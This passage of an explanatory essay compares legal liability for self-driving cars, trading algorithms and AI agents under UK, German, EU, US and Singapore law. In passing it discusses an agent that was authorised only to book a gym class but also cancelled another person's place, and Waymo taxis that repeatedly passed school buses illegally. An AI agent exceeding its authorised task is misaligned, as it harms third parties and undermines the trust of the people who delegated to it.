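Rane's conclusion that ordinary people should not be responsible for foreseeing AI behaviour is too general. McGee knew from driving through the junction in Key Largo that his car would not stop there unless he braked. Rane writes that Tesla's attempt to shift blame to McGee did not convince the jurors, but they assigned McGee two-thirds of the responsibility.

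### The cost of too much liability

Wider liability could discourage companies from selling useful machines. Abungu replies that the proposal covers only personal injuries caused by agents that work with little or no human oversight, and that careful developers could still win before a jury. This is partly reassuring, but even a developer that wins may pay a lot to reach a jury.

The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating raise a different objection to removing foreseeability from the question of duty. They argue that liability for unforeseeable harm will not make people more careful, because nobody can take precautions against something they cannot anticipate. Abungu concedes part of this but replies that the threat of liability may still encourage general precautions, such as using models that are easier to understand.

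Herbosch worries that much of an AI system's benefit may go to people who do not pay for it. For example, a driving system might cause 50 deaths a year on roads where human drivers would have caused 100. If the maker has to pay for all 50 deaths and receives nothing for those it prevented, it may decide not to sell the system, and more people will die. A negligence rule reduces this risk, because a maker that has taken every worthwhile precaution does not have to pay. The argument about lost innovation is therefore much stronger against making companies pay for every injury than against making them pay for careless testing. However, when a careful maker does not have to pay, the families of the 50 receive nothing from it.

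Herbosch concludes that courts should refine existing law instead of replacing it. He suggests, for example, treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, like a faulty part. He would also expect slightly less of people who supervise routine automated work, because nobody can pay close attention to it indefinitely. The experiments on vigilance support this second suggestion. It would help an attentive FSD driver more than one reading messages.

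### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade?

A Singapore case depended on what a trading firm knew about trades its program had made with no one watching. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 used a program to trade on it. On 19 April 2017, B2C2's program sold about 309 Ether for 3,092 Bitcoin, roughly 250 times their market value of about 12 Bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

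The trouble had begun when Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update the program that placed most of the orders on its exchange. That program could no longer fetch outside prices, and orders began to run out. Quoine's system then calculated that two customers who had borrowed Ether might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought Ether for them at the best available price, which came from B2C2's program. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had written that program to use a price of 10 Bitcoin whenever it found too few orders to calculate one. He did this partly to keep the program running and partly to protect the firm if something unexpected happened.

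Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because its customers had bought by mistake. This argument required B2C2 to have known of the mistake, or that it should have known and had behaved unconscionably. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the trial judge, Simon Thorley, looked at what Boonen had known when he wrote the program. He found no intention to exploit anybody's mistake, and B2C2 won (Singapore International Commercial Court's *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019)).

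In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal agreed that Quoine had broken its contract. The judges also looked at the programmer's knowledge, but WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* points out that they extended the period they considered up to the moment of the trades. Without that extension, a trader could discover that other people were making a mistake, leave his program running and keep the profit.

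The majority also said that the programmer need only have known of the type of mistake, because "Programmers are not expected to be prophets". The question was whether Boonen knew that only somebody acting under a mistake would ever accept his price, and meant to take advantage of it. They decided that he did not, and remarked that he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events". This remark fits poorly with their own rule, because Boonen did not need to foresee forgotten passwords to suspect that anyone paying 250 times the market price had made a mistake. But the majority also reasoned that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the contracts.

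Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He would have asked what B2C2 would have thought if it had known the circumstances of the trades as they happened. He thought a court could also consider whether it is unconscionable for a party to keep the benefit of a mistake after discovering it. The majority had rejected a similar argument from Quoine as artificial, because the traders had agreed to let their programs make contracts that no person had checked. The majority's approach gives traders more certainty, but Mance's is easier to apply to a learned program because it does not depend on what anyone had in mind when writing a rule.

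Thorley had left open whether his approach would suit programs that develop their own behaviour. The appeal judges stressed that B2C2's program was deterministic and did just what Boonen had programmed it to do. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* similarly describes deterministic programs as applying pre-programmed rules. But a trained steering network is normally deterministic too, although nobody wrote its rules. The judges' method works only if a person wrote the rule, because the court has to ask why that person wrote it. With a learned trading program, a court could ask what its makers had discovered in testing and what its operators had noticed while it ran.

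### Dividing responsibility for an agent's actions

*Acting with AI*, a 2026 proposal, would divide liability for an agent's actions according to control, authorization, reliance, foreseeability and deviation from the task. These factors can conflict. The man who wanted a gym class had authorized a booking but not the cancellation, and he had no control once the agent was running, but its first message gave him some warning that it might overstep.

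Matthias's argument assumes that a person either has enough knowledge and control to be responsible or is not responsible at all. Dividing liability in this way avoids that assumption. Most of the people and companies in these cases had some knowledge and some control, so the jurors in Miami could hold both McGee and Tesla responsible, in different proportions. But if everyone involved had very little knowledge or control, dividing responsibility among them does not increase the total, and the victim may still need compensation that does not depend on fault.

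## Laws that move liability from users to makers

Lawmakers can decide in advance who pays for a crash and who can be punished, so that courts don't have to work out what anybody foresaw. The British Parliament has done this most fully for self-driving cars. Germany and the European Union have adapted older rules, and American laws vary by state. In all these places, a driver's legal position depends much more on whether she was supposed to be watching the road than on whether the car's controller was learned or written by hand.

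### The British user-in-charge

Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car passes the self-driving test if its maker designed it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. It travels autonomously only if equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or the road to intervene immediately. A Tesla with FSD (Supervised) fails the test however well it drives, because Tesla requires the driver to watch the road. A car drives "legally" if its risk of breaking traffic law is acceptably low, so the government can approve a car that will occasionally break the law. The approval covers particular places and conditions, such as motorways in dry weather.

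The user-in-charge is a person in an approved car who could take the controls but is not driving while the system is on. She commits no offence arising from the way the car is driven. If Packin had been in such a car, he could not have been convicted for its speed. The immunity continues after she takes over if the car has left her in a position where a careful and competent driver would also have broken the law.

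The user still has some of a driver's duties. The immunity does not cover her condition or qualifications, so the drunk owner whom Douma and Palodichuk imagined could still be guilty of drink-driving. She is also responsible for unpaid tolls, for where she chooses to leave the car, and for how it drives if she has tampered with it to make the system work outside its approved conditions. UK Parliament made it a new offence to use an automated car if, when the system was switched on, it would have been obvious to a competent and careful user that the car's state made it dangerous. If somebody dies as a result, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. The offence depends on foresight, but only of dangers she could have noticed before setting off.

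The car may be able to issue a "transition demand", a signal that the user must take control by the end of a set period. The period must be long enough for her to prepare, and the car must keep driving safely until it ends. Her immunity ends with the period, but the car must also deal safely with a failure to respond. If it does not, she is not guilty of an offence that results from the car's failure. A demand to take over at once, like the one in Beckers and colleagues' experiment, would not end a British user's immunity, because it would not give her the time the Act requires.

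### What happens to the company

Every approved car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically its manufacturer, which is responsible for keeping it safe and legal. If the car does something that would be an offence if a human driver did it, the government can order the company to prevent similar incidents, compensate road users or pay a penalty. To decide whether the car's behaviour meets this test, officials imagine a person driving it and assume that nothing can be proved about that person's state of mind. They do not have to show that anyone at the company foresaw what the car would do.

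Only individuals can be imprisoned, mainly for misleading the government about safety. Giving it false safety information, or failing to provide required information, carries up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a higher risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures somebody. Prosecutors therefore need to connect the information to the kind of crash, not to the individual crash. The company has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions. A manager who agreed to the deception can be convicted as well as the company.

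These offences partly address Rane's worry that companies will avoid looking for dangers. A company cannot safely hide a bad test result that it has to report, but it might still gain by not running the test, unless the government requires the test for approval.

A 2018 law had already required insurers to compensate victims of accidents involving automated vehicles, according to Shoosmiths' *automated vehicles act spotlight on liability*. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the maker.

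Nobody in Britain has this immunity yet, because the government cannot approve any car until Parliament accepts a statement of safety principles. Consultation on the draft ended on 9 September 2026. According to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, officials were still to analyse the responses in October, and another consultation was due around the turn of the year. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) expects broader use of approved cars from 2027. One of the ten draft principles is that cars should behave predictably, but Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles* notes that the government decided against a separate principle of explainability. That is sensible if the aim is to let other road users anticipate the car, since people can predict some systems that nobody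 understands.

### Germany: the keeper pays

Under section 7 of Germany's *Road Traffic Act* (juris), a car's keeper, usually its owner, must compensate anyone injured by the car's operation, even if the keeper did nothing wrong. The only general exception is force majeure, such as a natural disaster. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), explains that a fault in the car's automation does not normally count as force majeure, because it is one of the risks of running a car. The victim can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. The limit on compensation for deaths and injuries is €10 million per accident when an automated system was driving, twice the ordinary limit.

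The person who switches on a Level 3 system is still legally the driver, according to the Act as published by Haufe. The New Jersey judges took a similar view of Packin, but the German driver, unlike him, may turn her attention away from the road. She must take over immediately if the car signals her to, or if she notices, or ought to notice, that the system can no longer be used as intended. According to a Bundestag document, "immediately" means without culpable delay, which a court judges case by case.

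If the car crashes, German civil law presumes that the driver was at fault, but she avoids liability if she proves that she took proper care. She has no special immunity from prosecution, and CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany* confirms that the general rules on criminal negligence still apply. A driver who was lawfully reading when the car swerved without warning has a strong defence under either country's law, though the British user would not need to show that she had been careful.

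### A maker's promise in the United States

American states have no common rule for Level 3. When Mercedes introduced its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in the United States, it said it would accept responsibility for crashes the system caused. Such a promise may help a victim or a driver get money from the company, but it does not bind a prosecutor or a criminal court. In California, the legal operator of an autonomous car is the person in the driver's seat or, if nobody is sitting there, whoever switched the system on. A court that followed Packin's case could therefore convict a Level 3 driver of speeding even if the company paid the fine. For an offence that requires negligence, the driver could argue that it was reasonable to look away from the road because the system was designed to allow it. American courts have had little chance to decide these questions because so few people ever had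 a Level 3 car.

### Almost nobody is selling Level 3

Drive Pilot was the only Level 3 system available to American drivers, according to Jacobs in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. It worked on certain roads in California and Nevada, in clear daylight, at up to 40 mph (64 km/h). The German version eventually reached 95 km/h, and drivers could check their phones as long as they could resume control within ten seconds, according to electrive's *Mercedes pauses Level 3 driving assistance* (2026).

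Mercedes has left Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class and EQS (Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*). The company is working on a version that works at up to 130 km/h but has given no date. BMW has dropped its own system from the updated 7 Series, and Stellantis shelved a planned one in 2025 (S&P Global, 2026). Germany had approved only the Mercedes and BMW systems, so there now seem to be no new Level 3 models for buyers in Germany or the United States. China has been running trials since December 2025, and the carmaker Changan expects mass production in 2027 (Gasgoo's *Zhao Fei*, 2026).

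BMW's development chief, Joachim Post, said too few customers would pay for the company's Level 3 autonomous driving option. According to BMWBLOG's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026), the option cost about €6,000 and worked up to 60 km/h, while BMW's Level 2 system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h. Buyers preferred the faster system, although it left them responsible for watching the road.

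### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. It covers more than cars and now counts software as a product in its own right. A manufacturer is strictly liable for injury, damage to private property or loss of private data caused by a defective product, meaning one that is less safe than people are entitled to expect.

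Several of the new rules apply directly to learned controllers. A court judging whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after the sale. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the cause was software still under its control. So if the maker of Matthias's robot pet could still update the pet's software, it could no longer escape liability just by showing that the pet had learned to gallop in the customer's flat.

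If a victim presents a plausible claim, the court can also order the manufacturer to disclose its relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, if the victim shows that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A person injured by a driving system, for example, would not have to explain which weights produced the wrong steering angle. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions.

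The most important defence for this subject covers defects that nobody could have discovered. The manufacturer must prove that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to find the defect, either when it sold the product or while it still controlled the product. Showing that it did not know about the defect is not enough. A company selling the drone networks that Bak and Tran analysed could hardly use this defence.

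It is less clear how the defence applies to a large driving network. The company might say that nobody could have found this particular error among all possible camera images. The victim might answer that everybody knew such networks make errors of this kind. The result may again depend on how broadly a court describes the defect that had to be discoverable. A narrow description would let makers escape liability for many of the unexpected errors that learned controllers are most likely to make.

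The directive also changes who bears the risk when a user is careless. In the Key Largo case, Tesla owes only its 33% share of the compensation. Under the directive, an injured bystander can claim the full amount from a liable manufacturer even if someone else, such as the driver, was also at fault. The manufacturer can then try to recover part of it from the driver. If the injured person was also careless, the court may reduce the compensation.

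The stranger who lost her place at the gym would receive nothing under these rules, because they don't cover the loss of a place on a waiting list. The rules also exempt free, open-source software developed outside commercial activity, which may protect the developers of programs like OpenClaw. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove in claims involving AI, including claims against businesses that use it. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so those claims still depend on each country's own law.

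### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, owned by Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. In September 2025, one stopped beside a school bus that was letting children off in Atlanta, then drove around it while the bus's stop arm was out. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses since the start of the school year. Some happened after Waymo changed its software to prevent them. In December, the company recalled more than 3,000 cars for another software update. The district reported further violations after that, and the NTSB began its own investigation in January 2026.

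Texas law treats the owner of an automated driving system as the operator for traffic offences. When Waymo's cars passed school buses while children were getting on or off, passengers could not have prevented it, and nobody seriously suggested blaming them. The first incident may have surprised Waymo, but after several reports it could foresee this kind of error and where it was likely to happen. The school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses, and Waymo declined. That precaution would have worked without anyone predicting which bus a car would pass, though it would also have left people without Waymo's taxis for several hours a day.

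The case shows an advantage of holding the company responsible, because one recall can change every car in the fleet. It also shows that a maker may know about a fault and still struggle to correct it. Even without a driver, a company might still have someone to blame. Waymo employs remote workers who give its cars guidance in confusing situations, and a worker who gives a wrong answer could become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

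California had to change its law to deal with smaller offences. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn but couldn't issue a ticket because there was no driver. Since July 2026, officers have been able to issue the company a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The notice is not a fine, but the company must report it to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which can investigate and, if necessary, restrict or suspend the company's permit. For a company with thousands of cars, losing the permit would matter far more than a traffic fine.

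### One crash under each set of rules

Suppose a Level 3 car is driving itself on a motorway while its user reads, as the rules allow. Sunlight reflected from a tanker produces an unusual camera image, and the car swerves without warning and injures a motorcyclist. No known test would have found the error, and the company has been honest with the authorities. The last row of the table covers the same error in a driverless taxi.

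| Rules | Who pays the motorcyclist | Can the user be punished? | Can the company be punished? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, once cars are approved | The car's insurer | Not for how the car drove | Yes, by a civil penalty, without proof of fault |
| Germany | The keeper's insurer, up to €10 million | Only if she was careless | Unlikely without carelessness |
| EU directive, in addition to national law | The maker, unless it proves that nobody could have found the defect | The directive does not deal with punishment | The directive does not deal with punishment |
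| US, Level 3 | Depends on the state and on proof of negligence or a defect | Possibly, for an offence that needs no fault | Unlikely without carelessness |
| California, driverless taxi | The company, if the motorcyclist proves negligence or a defect | There is no user | By a notice and possible action against its permit |

The motorcyclist is best protected in Britain and Germany, where an insurer pays even though nobody was at fault. The EU directive might not help him at all, because it gives the maker a defence for this sort of error. In the United States, he may recover little if everyone was careful and no court finds a defect. Germany made vehicle keepers liable without fault long before anyone built a learned controller, and this old rule deals with an unforeseeable error better than the directive's newer rule on products.

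### Should the maker be liable?

The main argument for moving liability is that a maker can test the system, correct it and insure against a fairly steady number of crashes. A user who may lawfully read a book while the car drives itself can do little except maintain the car and respond to its signals, so holding her liable for a sudden swerve would not make anybody safer.

One objection is that users may become careless if they know somebody else will pay. The British and German rules mostly address this by keeping some duties for the user. But they differ about a user who looks up, sees that her car is heading for a cyclist and does nothing. In Britain the immunity seems to protect her from any driving offence. In Germany she may be liable if she ought to have realised that the system was failing. The German rule seems fairer when she has plenty of time to act, but under it a court may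 decide, with hindsight, that the danger was obvious to someone who was entitled to be reading.

Cost is a more practical objection. BMW's Level 3 system needed extra sensors and duplicate brakes, steering and power supplies so that a single fault could not cause a loss of control. These parts make the car safer when nobody is watching the road, but also more expensive. The withdrawal of Level 3 is only weak evidence that liability keeps useful products off the market, because BMW and Mercedes mainly attributed it to expensive equipment, weak demand and the few situations in which their systems worked.

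There will also be disputes about who was in control. A British user who claims immunity must prove that the system was driving and that no transition period had run out, and the company may hold most of the evidence. German law requires Level 3 cars to record when the system was on and when it signalled the driver to take over. Even so, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages report that insurers who have paid a victim often fail to recover the money from the manufacturer, because software faults are hard to prove and access to the data is limited. Until that changes, German keepers will continue to pay much of the cost through their premiums.

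Chinese rules adopted in 2025 make the carmaker mainly responsible while a Level 3 system is driving, but City News Service's *A Big Leap in Chinese Autonomous Driving Has Arrived, With Caveats* reports that they leave criminal liability unsettled. Gong Min, an analyst at the bank UBS, expects heated disputes over whether the conditions for using the system were met when a crash happened. Independent access to the car's logs would settle many of these disputes. A rule like the EU's, which presumes a defect when a company withholds evidence, gives the company a reason to provide it.

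A maker can avoid the British rules altogether by selling its car as Level 2, even if the car can steer itself for hours at 130 km/h. Laws that protect users only at Level 3 and above therefore give companies a reason to stop just short of Level 3, and the experiments on vigilance suggest that drivers most need protection just below that level. The EU directive has an advantage here because it covers defective Level 2 systems too, and a maker cannot reduce what it owes an injured bystander by blaming the driver.
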